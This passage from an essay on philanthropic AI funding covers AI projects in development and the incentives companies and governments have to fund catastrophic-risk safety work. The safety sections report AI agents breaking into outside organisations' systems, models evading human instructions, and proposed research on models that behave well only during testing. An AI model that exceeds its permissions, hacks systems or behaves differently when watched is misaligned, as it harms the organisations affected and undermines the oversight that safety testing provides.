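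Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's. Michigan Public reported the adjusted 23% decrease as not statistically significant, but its readers would probably not guess that failures were slightly more common in the AI group before adjustment.

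The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which would have been an unusually large effect for a pop-up window. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That is 14 times as many as this trial enrolled, and the team decided not to extend it.

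The family doctors were more likely to rate diagnoses and treatments as appropriate when clinicians had the tool. But they judged about 4% of a sample of red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinicians ignored 23% of the alerts in that sample.

The model cost 4 cents per patient. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, the model fees come to $8 per failure prevented. Agweyu and colleagues also found that spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, although they ran that analysis after seeing the main results. Neither figure includes the cost of the rest of the system. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017. Clinicians used an earlier version of AI Consult in only about 60% of visits because they had to click a button to use it, and the redesigned tool helped more once managers began encouraging staff to use it. A clinic that still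 keeps paper records would first have to pay for all of this.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial, but AI Consult would have existed without the grant. Penda was already using the tool, and OpenAI had provided computing credits and technical advice. At about 1,000 patients a day, the model would cost the whole network roughly $15,000 a year, which Penda could perhaps afford. The grant paid for an independent test of whether patients got better. Companies sometimes pay for evidence, as OpenAI did when it helped to run the earlier study. But a trial of 139,000 people is a much worse investment for them, because Penda can replace GPT-4o with a competitor's model at any time.

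The result disappointed people who had hoped for a large effect, but it is useful because it gives health ministries good reason not to expect one from a tool like this in well-run city clinics. Clinics with lower standards of care might gain more, though nobody can infer that from Penda's patients.

### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

In mid-2024, World Bank researchers tested AI tutoring in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that students spent six weeks learning English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. About 800 first-year students took part. They met twice a week after school, and teachers gave them topics and writing tasks, according to The Decoder.

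The programme raised test scores by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. Girls, who started behind boys, made especially large gains.

The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. That implies students normally gain only about 0.16 to 0.21 standard deviations a year, so the comparison is impressive partly because students learn so little from ordinary lessons. The same gain would equal less schooling where students learn faster.

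The trial also tested extra lessons, teachers and a chatbot together. To measure the chatbot's contribution, researchers would need to compare the programme with the same number of extra lessons without AI. The programme also lasted only six weeks, so it couldn't show whether the gains would last. World Bank analysts have since reproduced the calculations, according to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), but that doesn't address either problem.

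The software needed no subsidy, because the programme used free AI tools (Vota, 2025, *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria*). Some students with a device and a connection could have used Copilot on their own, but Microsoft had no plan to keep a teacher in the room with them twice a week. A donor who bought chatbot subscriptions for these schools would have changed very little. Somebody did have to pay for the teachers' time, but since a public institution organised the trial, even that may not depend on charity.

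### New uses for old drugs

David Fajgenbaum was a medical student at the University of Pennsylvania when doctors diagnosed him with Castleman disease, a rare disorder. He experimented on his own blood to find an existing drug that might help. In 2022 he co-founded Every Cure, a nonprofit that uses AI to do the same kind of search across all approved drugs and all diseases.

Every Cure's software searches biomedical knowledge for links between drugs and illnesses and scores each pair by how likely the drug is to work. Staff then choose which matches to study, looking for those that could relieve the most suffering per dollar, according to the group's annual report, Every Cure (2026). ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, has paid for much of this work, and its *MATRIX* states that the scores will be public.

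The agency first allocated up to $48 million, mainly to build the platform. In February 2026 it promised up to $76 million more over three years, according to Global Genes' *ARPA-H to Provide Every Cure up to $76 Million* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the new money will pay for laboratory and other early studies of at least 20 drugs and clinical trials of another 10. That is about $2.5 million per drug if all the money goes to these studies.

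Every Cure originally hoped to find 100 promising treatments within five years and move 25 of them into further research. Those are targets for finding and testing drugs, and a high score is only a reason to run a trial. Global Genes reports that one top match in an early ranking of about 3,000 drugs was for a drug that had recently saved a patient's life. One encouraging case can't show how often the ranking is right. Estimating how many lives each dollar saves would require results from a series of completed trials, including the failures.

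Premise 1 clearly fails here, because a drug company can rarely recover the cost of testing a cheap drug that its competitors also sell. But the government also funds this work. ARPA-H has offered Every Cure up to $124 million in total, so a $10 million gift might pay for trials that the agency would have funded anyway. The gift would add more if it went to good candidates that the federal money didn't reach.

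The donor could also give to a smaller charity such as Cures Within Reach, whose *AI Validation* programme lets researchers apply for up to $100,000 to run an early clinical trial of a drug that AI has suggested. The donor's $10 million could fund about 100 of these trials, or about four drugs at Every Cure's average cost per drug. Early trials can identify drugs that deserve a larger trial, but they seldom prove that a treatment works. Companies won't pay for the larger trials of most of these drugs, so another funder would have to.

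### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

The costs in these cases fall into four parts, and the model is now the smallest of them for farmers, patients and students.

| Case | Model | Local data and adaptation | Delivery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecasts | Free | Rainfall records and tests of seven models | Less than half a cent per farmer | Surveys, plus trials of other forecasts |
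| Kenyan clinics | 4 cents per patient | Kenyan medical guidelines and links to records | Staff training and encouragement | A trial of 9,691 patients; the next might need 139,000 |
| Nigerian tutoring | Free | Topics and writing tasks | Teachers, computers and classrooms | A trial with about 800 students |
| Old drugs | Up to $48 million for the platform | Part of the platform | Persuading doctors to prescribe | Up to $76 million for studies and trials |

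Weather forecasting shows how quickly a donor's product can become unnecessary. Traditional forecasting models may need hundreds of millions of dollars of infrastructure. Nvidia's FourCastNet appeared in 2022, Google and others released their own AI models, and some of these run on a desktop computer. A donor who spent $10 million in 2021 on an AI weather model for poor countries would probably have bought a head start of a few years at most. Rain gauges bought with the same money would have become more valuable as the models improved, because forecasters need local measurements to choose between models and correct their errors.

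Penda's history is similar. In 2019 and 2020 it built a rule-based system that reminded clinicians how to treat common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that this system, together with other improvements, raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. The rules covered only a narrow range of illnesses, whereas a general-purpose model could later check every visit. Penda gave GPT-4o instructions about local diseases, guidelines and clinics, and didn't have to train its own medical model. It also kept the electronic records that both systems relied on.

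An AI developer could raise its prices or withdraw an older model that a clinic depends on, so tools that can switch models easily, as Penda's can, are safer for a donor to support. Low prices also don't help a clinic without electricity, a farmer whose number isn't on any list or a researcher who needs 139,000 patients.

This is a reason for the donor considering the X-ray proposal not to pay engineers to train a new model from scratch. It would make more sense to test the best existing model on X-rays from clinics without a radiologist, connect it to their equipment and find out whether patients get treated sooner. If the model works well, most of the $10 million could go to more clinics or a larger trial. If it works badly on local patients, the donor will have learned what data is missing.

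Premise 1 holds for products with paying customers, including the general-purpose models that the Kenyan clinics and Nigerian schools used. It doesn't hold for forecasts that farmers can share, new uses of old drugs, prevention research that outlasts a patent, services for people who can't pay, or independent trials of cheap software. India's agriculture ministry, the World Bank and ARPA-H were all involved in work on these benefits, so they aren't neglected just because companies don't fund them. A donor is more likely to displace these public funders' money than a company's. The best opportunities are the tests and local work that neither companies nor public funders have agreed to fund, but a donor can't count on a return of 100 to 1 from them. The monsoon programme cost little because it used models, phone lists and messaging systems that others had already paid for.

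## What companies spend on preventing catastrophe, and why it may fall short

Companies clearly pay for some of the work of preventing catastrophe. AI developers employ hundreds of people to make AI safe, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back new models. But premise 3 is that nobody profits enough from preventing a catastrophe. Unlike a farmer who gets a free rain forecast, someone who survives because a developer was careful never finds out, and never pays for it. A donor therefore needs to know which parts of the work companies will leave undone.

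### A loss larger than the company

Suppose an AI developer is worth $100 billion and its system could cause a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion, a thousand times as much. Courts could then take everything the company owned and still leave 99.9% of the damage unpaid. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $200 million would lower the chance of the catastrophe from 0.3% to 0.2%. The expected savings are:

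for the company: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

for the world: 0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion

The company would be spending $200 million to save itself $100 million, so it refuses if it cares only about profit, even though the measure would prevent $500 of expected harm for every dollar spent. At a capture share of 0.001, the company receives a thousandth of the benefit of preventing harm. If it spends until another dollar would save it only a dollar, it stops when that dollar would still save the world $1,000.

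In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all affiliated with OpenAI, explain that companies may give too little weight to the worst outcomes if they can't lose more than they are able to pay. They add that much of the harm from AI falls on people who never bought the product, as when a car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians. Future generations cannot sue a company or switch to a competitor. Even today's customers will struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't easily pay more for a safer one. The company may not know either, and if it is overconfident, it will spend less on safety than it should even for its own sake.

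The gap narrows as developers grow. Anthropic's market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The harm in the example would be about 77 times that value. A global catastrophe would also ruin or kill many of the company's own staff and customers. Askell and colleagues accept that companies won't ignore such harm entirely, although companies may still give it too little weight.

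The company has a better reason to act if the measure also prevents smaller accidents. Suppose it lowers the chance of a $2 billion lawsuit, which the company could pay in full, from 10% to 4%. That saves another $120 million in expected costs, bringing the total saving to $220 million. The measure costs $200 million, so the company buys it, mainly because of the lawsuit. The world gets $100 billion of protection as a by-product.

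### How rivals undo the incentive

Now suppose that the measure delays the company's next model by two months and that it has one equally strong rival. If only one of them adopts the measure, customers worth $300 million in profit move to the other. If both adopt it, each keeps its customers and gains the $20 million left over from the calculation above. The company's profit depends on what both of them do:

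| | Rival adopts the measure | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts it | $20 million gain | $280 million loss |
| Company skips it | $300 million gain | No change |

Each company does better by skipping the safety measure, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and give up $20 million each, and the world loses the protection. Business stealing worth $300 million deters them from adopting the measure.

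Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because both companies would be better off if they could rely on each other to be careful. They list five conditions that help, most of which correspond to numbers in the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain more than $20 million from it, if a company that is careful alone loses less than $280 million, if one that cheats gains less than $300 million, or if both suffer when neither is careful. They also need to trust each other. Drug companies gain from being early too, but Askell and colleagues think regulation, lawsuits and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products than AI companies do.

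The argument assumes that being first to market is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. In 2026 the leading US developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so a company can lose its lead after a short delay. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute.

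A year earlier, more than a dozen AI professionals gave a similar account in CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (2025), saying that companies were taking shortcuts in safety testing to keep up with competitors. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told AI staff in a memo to stop "building nanny products". Some of CNBC's sources were anonymous or had left the companies, and one ran technology at a firm that sells security audits. Their accounts are good evidence that staff felt pressure, but they don't show how much testing the companies dropped.

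### Why companies pay for safety anyway

From these incentives alone, one would expect very little safety work, but companies also face pressure to do it, much of it commercial. A business will not let an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) handle its accounts if the agent ignores instructions. Developers can also face lawsuits, a risk Anthropic listed when it registered to sell shares to the public in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

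Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI, even a rival's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). If that is right, the bottom-right cell of the table should show a loss for both companies, which makes an agreement to be careful more attractive. But a company can still hope that its rival will pay to prevent the incident.

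Amodei thinks competition can improve safety as well as weaken it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he writes, almost always become much more interested in the practice soon afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and claims that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

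He is the only source for this story, and his company benefits from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, likes the mechanism but doubts that it helps overall. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a developer that leads on safety by also leading on capability draws others into both races, and that the best current practice is still "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic. Recruitment can spread a habit that researchers admire, but we can infer little from this about whether companies would adopt one that loses them most of their lead.

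Companies also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues point out that people who care about others run and work in these companies. They warn that treating companies as if profit were their only motive can make that true.

Commercial incentives work best when customers can see a fault and the company can recover from it. According to CNBC, OpenAI released a model in April 2025 even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and later admitted publicly that this was the wrong call. A system like the one in Karnofsky's example, which passes every test, would give testers no such warning, and customers would have no reason to complain until it was too late.

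### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years. No customer was waiting for the results, so the promise is a useful test of whether a company will pay for safety work that will not earn money soon.

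OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, less than a year later. Kahn reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that about six people familiar with the team's work all said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders also repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had stopped its more ambitious projects. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

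The promise was also too vague to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have shown before the final year that OpenAI had broken its word. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's capacity had since grown tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total.

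Profit may not explain the whole episode. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Altman soon returned, and the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the trouble began earlier. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

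Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing an approach that gave much more weight to testing models under development than to theories about how to make future models safe. This approach has a scientific rationale, since researchers can learn a lot from real systems. The approach also moves safety work closer to the products that OpenAI sells, where the company has more reason to pay for it.

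### How many people work on safety

The large developers don't publish safety budgets or headcounts. When they declined to give a Bloomberg columnist any figures in early 2026, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Together, the four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3% worked on safety.

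Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, to include aligning AI with human values, keeping systems secure and protecting users' mental health, so many of the 373 people it counted probably do little to prevent a global catastrophe. The firm also included temporary fellows and people who report bugs for rewards. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who doesn't describe their job online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low. Anthropic said it spreads safety work across its main teams and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number, but didn't give its own figure.

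The count also gives a rough estimate of spending. If each person costs $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the four companies spend $373 million a year. If Glass.ai missed two-thirds of the staff and each person costs $3 million, the total is about $3.4 billion. Even the higher figure is only about 4% of OpenAI's annualized operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. Neither estimate includes computing power, which the superalignment team lacked.

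Having a low share of staff working on safety does not prove that a company does too little. Mint notes that a core team of about a dozen, at a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on the shapes of proteins. The columnist uses this example to show how much publicity a small humanitarian project can bring, but it also suggests that a small team with enough computing power can solve a hard problem. A safety team's size could matter less than what it is allowed to do with its findings and whether it can delay a product.

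### Delays and staff moves in 2026

During 2026, several developers reported that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, mostly in tests that went wrong. In September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it had postponed releases and paused training to improve security, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*.

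Anthropic announced at the end of November that it would delay pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. If Glass.ai's count of 119 was about right, these transfers roughly doubled the number of people doing this work. Anthropic also stopped the general release of some new models. After training a model more advanced than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help build more capable ones.

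Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic to delay training its latest model. But Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, observes that pressure on developers to slow down had grown after months of news about models evading human instructions. Companies under such pressure rarely have to choose between conscience and commercial caution, because both favor slowing down.

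A delay can cost far more than a safety team. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expected to happen in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks of that contract would cost about $4.3 billion, more than the higher guess for a year's safety staff at all four developers. The delay itself would cost less than that because Anthropic can use the chips for other work in the meantime, but an estimate based only on staff would leave this cost out.

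Outsiders cannot check how long the delay is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's updated commercial models came out in November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds were due to buy them that day. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

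Mowshowitz concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. A month later the company announced the delay and the 14-day rule without waiting for its rivals, so he was too pessimistic about small steps. Neither step is large enough to show what Anthropic would do if safety required it to fall a year behind.

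Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic questioned whether managers would put safety before expansion, according to an Axios report cited by CoinGape and based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the companies. Some researchers wanted to limit access to the most advanced models, and others wanted to stop training them. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, Mrinank Sharma, had already left in February with a farewell message about constant pressure to "set aside what matters most", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

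### Which safety work companies have less reason to fund

Much of the work that Anthropic expanded in 2026 also protects its business. The company fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to stop hackers from stealing its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. This security work reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because a thief with the weights could run the model without safeguards. But the weights are also the product, and almost any company would guard something so valuable.

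Companies also have good reason to fund misuse filters, since a model that helps a terrorist would bring lawsuits and scandal. But filters block some legitimate customers, which loses the company revenue, so a developer left to itself will probably set them more loosely than the public would like. It will spend most readily on reliability, because that is part of what customers are buying.

Companies are harder to persuade to accept an independent audit, because it may reassure customers but may also find a fault that delays a product. Anthropic has nevertheless begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. This is better evidence against premise 3 than another internal team would be. But while the arrangement is voluntary, a company can end it or limit what the evaluators see when acting on their findings would be expensive. A donor who pays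 for an audit has the same problem if the company can refuse access.

Companies also differ in how willing they are to publish bad news. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and then announced that its models had broken into three organisations. According to KTVU, Google disclosed similar break-ins from May only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Outside researchers risk less by publishing such findings. When AI agents tried to break into a government website, the evaluation group Transluce wrote that the agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but that it could not confidently blame the company.

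AI developers have the least to gain from research that could justify stopping development. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. To reach that conclusion, his staff would have to produce and accept evidence against the company's own business. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Its staff may do this research honestly, but donors have good reason to want the same question studied by people whose jobs don't depend on the answer.

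A company gives up less under a law that also binds its rivals. A rule requiring both companies in the table to adopt the measure would leave each $20 million better off. This may help to explain why Amodei wants testing to be mandatory and regulators to be able to block the training of dangerous models. As the ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* warns, a developer could also favour rules that hurt competitors more than itself. Policy research by people outside the companies is therefore useful even when the companies are asking for regulation.

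The ARM Fund raises money for safety researchers at nonprofits and universities, so it has an interest in finding gaps in what companies do. It credits the large developers with work on supervising current models and testing them for dangerous capabilities. But it says they largely neglect the theory of alignment, methods for understanding small models in detail, and ways of making models resist deliberate attempts to fool them, and that they hire established researchers but do little to train new ones. The list seems to date from about the time the developers set up their own $10 million safety fund, so donors should check whether it still holds, especially for resistance to deliberate attacks, which paying customers now want.

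Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that the labs might pursue "essentially all relevant angles", but he also warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions. Ten years later, both have partly happened. Developers now do much of the technical work he wanted to fund, using computing power that few charities could afford. But he also planned to fund policy analysis independent of AI companies, which the companies can't provide themselves. A company can also drop a neglected problem within a year of taking it up, as happened with the superalignment team.

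The donor's $10 million for research on loss of control could therefore displace a lot of company money or almost none, depending on the project. Funding work to stop today's agents from exceeding their permissions would have been far-sighted in 2016, but after the break-ins every developer has an urgent reason to pay for it. The money would add more if it funded research on whether safety tests can catch a system that behaves well only during testing, especially if the researchers may publish whatever they find. They would still need access to advanced models, which usually depends on the companies whose tests might fail.

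## What governments fund and what they avoid

Premise 4 is that governments won't pay for any work on catastrophic risk that companies leave undone. In 2014 two well-placed researchers largely agreed. Tom Dietterich told GiveWell that funding agencies tended to care less about safety research than about making AI systems more capable. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for a digital assistant in the 2000s, and several people from that project went on to develop Apple's Siri. Dietterich thought research grants would draw academics to safety, although proposals might be hard to judge. He hoped the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, would eventually take an interest.

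Stuart Russell thought funding from DARPA or the NSF was "conceivable but unlikely" until the field had a technical framework, according to GiveWell's notes. He knew of an Air Force programme on testing autonomous systems but expected it to focus on next-generation military craft and weapons. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that the government funders interested in AI risk were heavily constrained.

Ten years later, the two agencies that Russell named are funding the subject together. In June 2026 they launched AI Forge, which pays universities to study interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control, and resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), says that many important problems remain underexplored because they "lack immediate commercial applications". DARPA therefore endorses premise 3, though its funding of this work counts against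 premise 4.

### Paying to test for dangerous capabilities

A defender of premise 4 could argue that public agencies avoid any work that builds or draws out a dangerous capability, even to test for it. Ministers don't want to justify spending public money on getting a chatbot to design viruses. Donors would then have to pay for the tests.

The UK government funds work on AI risk through its AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the science department. AISI tests leading AI systems before companies release them. To find the worst that a model can do, testers rephrase their requests, give the model tools and try many times, because a determined criminal wouldn't give up after one refusal. In October 2026 AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with their developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences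 against growing AI risks* (2026). The US has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

Biology offers better support for the argument. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch. Many of the scientists wanted to protect people, for example by learning which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. The government exempted some projects, and in December 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review for such proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy.

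So a government can abandon protective research because the research is dangerous. But donors shouldn't necessarily have taken over. Whoever funded the work, a laboratory accident could have started the outbreak that scientists hoped to prevent. In 2014 the government also asked privately funded laboratories to stop.

Most AI testing carries less of this risk because the tester studies a model the company has already built, whereas the virologist makes a virus that may never have existed. A closer parallel would be a researcher who trains a model to deceive people, to see whether safety tests catch it. If a scandal made public agencies nervous about that kind of experiment, donors would be the obvious replacement funders, and they would have to decide for themselves whether the model was safe to create.

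Concern about AISI's independence is a more immediate reason for donors to fund testing. OpenAI contributes to one of the institute's research funds. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new government AI biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The government is putting £165 million into the whole biosecurity programme. None of this proves that British testers go easy on either company, but a donor could reasonably pay for a second group of testers who take no money from the developers or from a government that needs the developers' help.

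### Whether governments will refuse to back dangerous AI

The opposite argument is that donors would be less necessary if governments refused to back dangerous AI. The danger might then be partly self-limiting, because developers would run out of money or permission before they built anything catastrophic.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, expressed a similar view about researchers in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He saw clear incentives for criminals to write computer viruses but few for researchers to develop an AI that threatened society, which he thought made a serious incident less likely. He didn't expect risks from advanced AI to be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, though he said a threat might arise by accident in the very long run. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 came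 only 12 years later and, though far from catastrophic, didn't require anyone to have a motive for causing them.

AI developers also rely much less on public money than virologists do. The gain-of-function pause mattered because so many laboratories depended on federal grants. The four largest technology companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, so an agency could barely slow them down by withholding grants.

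Governments could still pass laws to stop dangerous AI. Russell told GiveWell that advanced AI would probably be much easier to police than engineered germs, because building it takes a lot of infrastructure and expertise, while nearly anyone can splice genes into bacteria in a basic lab. If he was right, the main obstacle is that governments don't want to pass such laws.

They have strong reasons not to. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, according to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute. Much of that money probably went to ordinary computing, but the Pentagon has since also turned to the most advanced AI models. By 2025 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with it, and that December it launched a platform to give its three million staff access to commercial chatbots. A dispute with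 the White House over the use of Anthropic's products later put the company's place on the platform in doubt.

Competition with China makes restraint harder. Chatham House notes that successive US administrations have described AI dominance as the factor that will decide geopolitics this century. The current administration wants to pursue that dominance faster by making the US military an "AI-first" fighting force. China, under its doctrine of civil–military fusion, expects private companies to help modernise its army. Each government can cite the other as a reason not to slow down, like the two companies that both skipped the safety measure. A government could make both companies adopt the measure, but the US and China have no such authority above them.

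Military spending on AI doesn't automatically raise the risk of a global catastrophe. A drone that recognises tanks, for example, won't escape human control. But armed forces now use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. Fox (2025) also warns in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that military partnerships give AI companies political leverage, which could make later restrictions harder to pass.

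American safety funding is part of the competition over AI. In its report on AI Forge's research challenges, DARPA (2026) presents the programme as a way to base "American AI dominance" on secure and reliable systems. A government with this goal has good reason to fund research that makes powerful AI dependable enough for soldiers to use, but little reason to fund a study that might conclude that nobody should build the next model.

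### Public budgets in 2026

Fox, who works at a Berlin think tank, argued in March 2025 that politicians had little to gain from AI safety while the public was focused on other things. In a 2024 survey he cites, 75% of US adults preferred safe development to racing for extremely powerful AI, but people didn't care enough to put the subject on the political agenda. He thought a major accident, mass job losses or another shock would probably change this within one to three years.

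Britain's budget in October 2026 fits his prediction fairly well. A year earlier, the science department, DSIT (2025), had planned to give AISI £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain current operations, slightly less than the £66 million it received in 2025/26. Months of security incidents followed, including one in which an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury responded with an extra £120 million for AISI, without specifying a period. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

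The industry association techUK had asked for more AISI funding. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts at least £415 million of new money for AI security, compared with £140 million for a programme that backs British AI companies. But £165 million of the security money goes to biological defences and £130 million to cyber defences. These can reduce catastrophic risk, since disease surveillance works whether or not an AI helped to design the germ, but they do little to prevent loss of control. The main new commitments against loss of control are AISI's £120 million and another £40 million, listed separately in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

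Dietterich's complaint about funders' priorities also remains partly true. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is nearly seven times what AISI was due to receive over the same period before the increase. Britain also spends public money on near-term benefits. HM Treasury reports that AI helps the National Health Service analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of its total. A rich country's health service can buy such a tool itself, unlike the clinics in the donor's X-ray proposal.

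Other governments have set aside much less for dedicated safety bodies. The US spending law for the 2026 financial year allowed up to $10 million for CAISI, which equals the donor's budget. Canada set up its AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In 2025 the European Commission offered about €9 million to contractors to help its AI Office assess risks such as loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. These figures understate total public spending because they leave out classified work and safety research funded through ordinary university grants.

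The European Union relies more on law than on research grants. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks at their own expense. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, roughly OpenAI's current rate, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, enough to make many safety measures worth their cost. The US has no comparable federal law.

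The Act requires developers to test with methods that reflect the state of the art. This gives donors an unusual opportunity, because if independent researchers they fund invent a better test, European law can push every large developer to adopt it. The effect depends on how firmly the Commission enforces the rules, and it has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.

Governments could clearly afford more. Fox estimated that companies, governments, universities and charities together spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, the research aimed at making AI act as people intend. He assumed that the world's AI safety institutes accounted for $100 million of it. AISI alone may now spend more than that. He proposed a global fund to which 11 countries would each add 1% of their public research budgets. Their combined GDP is about $60 trillion. If they spend 3% of it on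 research and governments pay a fifth of the bill, the arithmetic is:

$60 trillion × 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.01 = $3.6 billion a year

That is nine times his estimate of all alignment spending, yet the change would barely affect national budgets. Fox acknowledges that alignment may be unsolvable, but he thinks governments would benefit from learning that too.

### Who chooses the research

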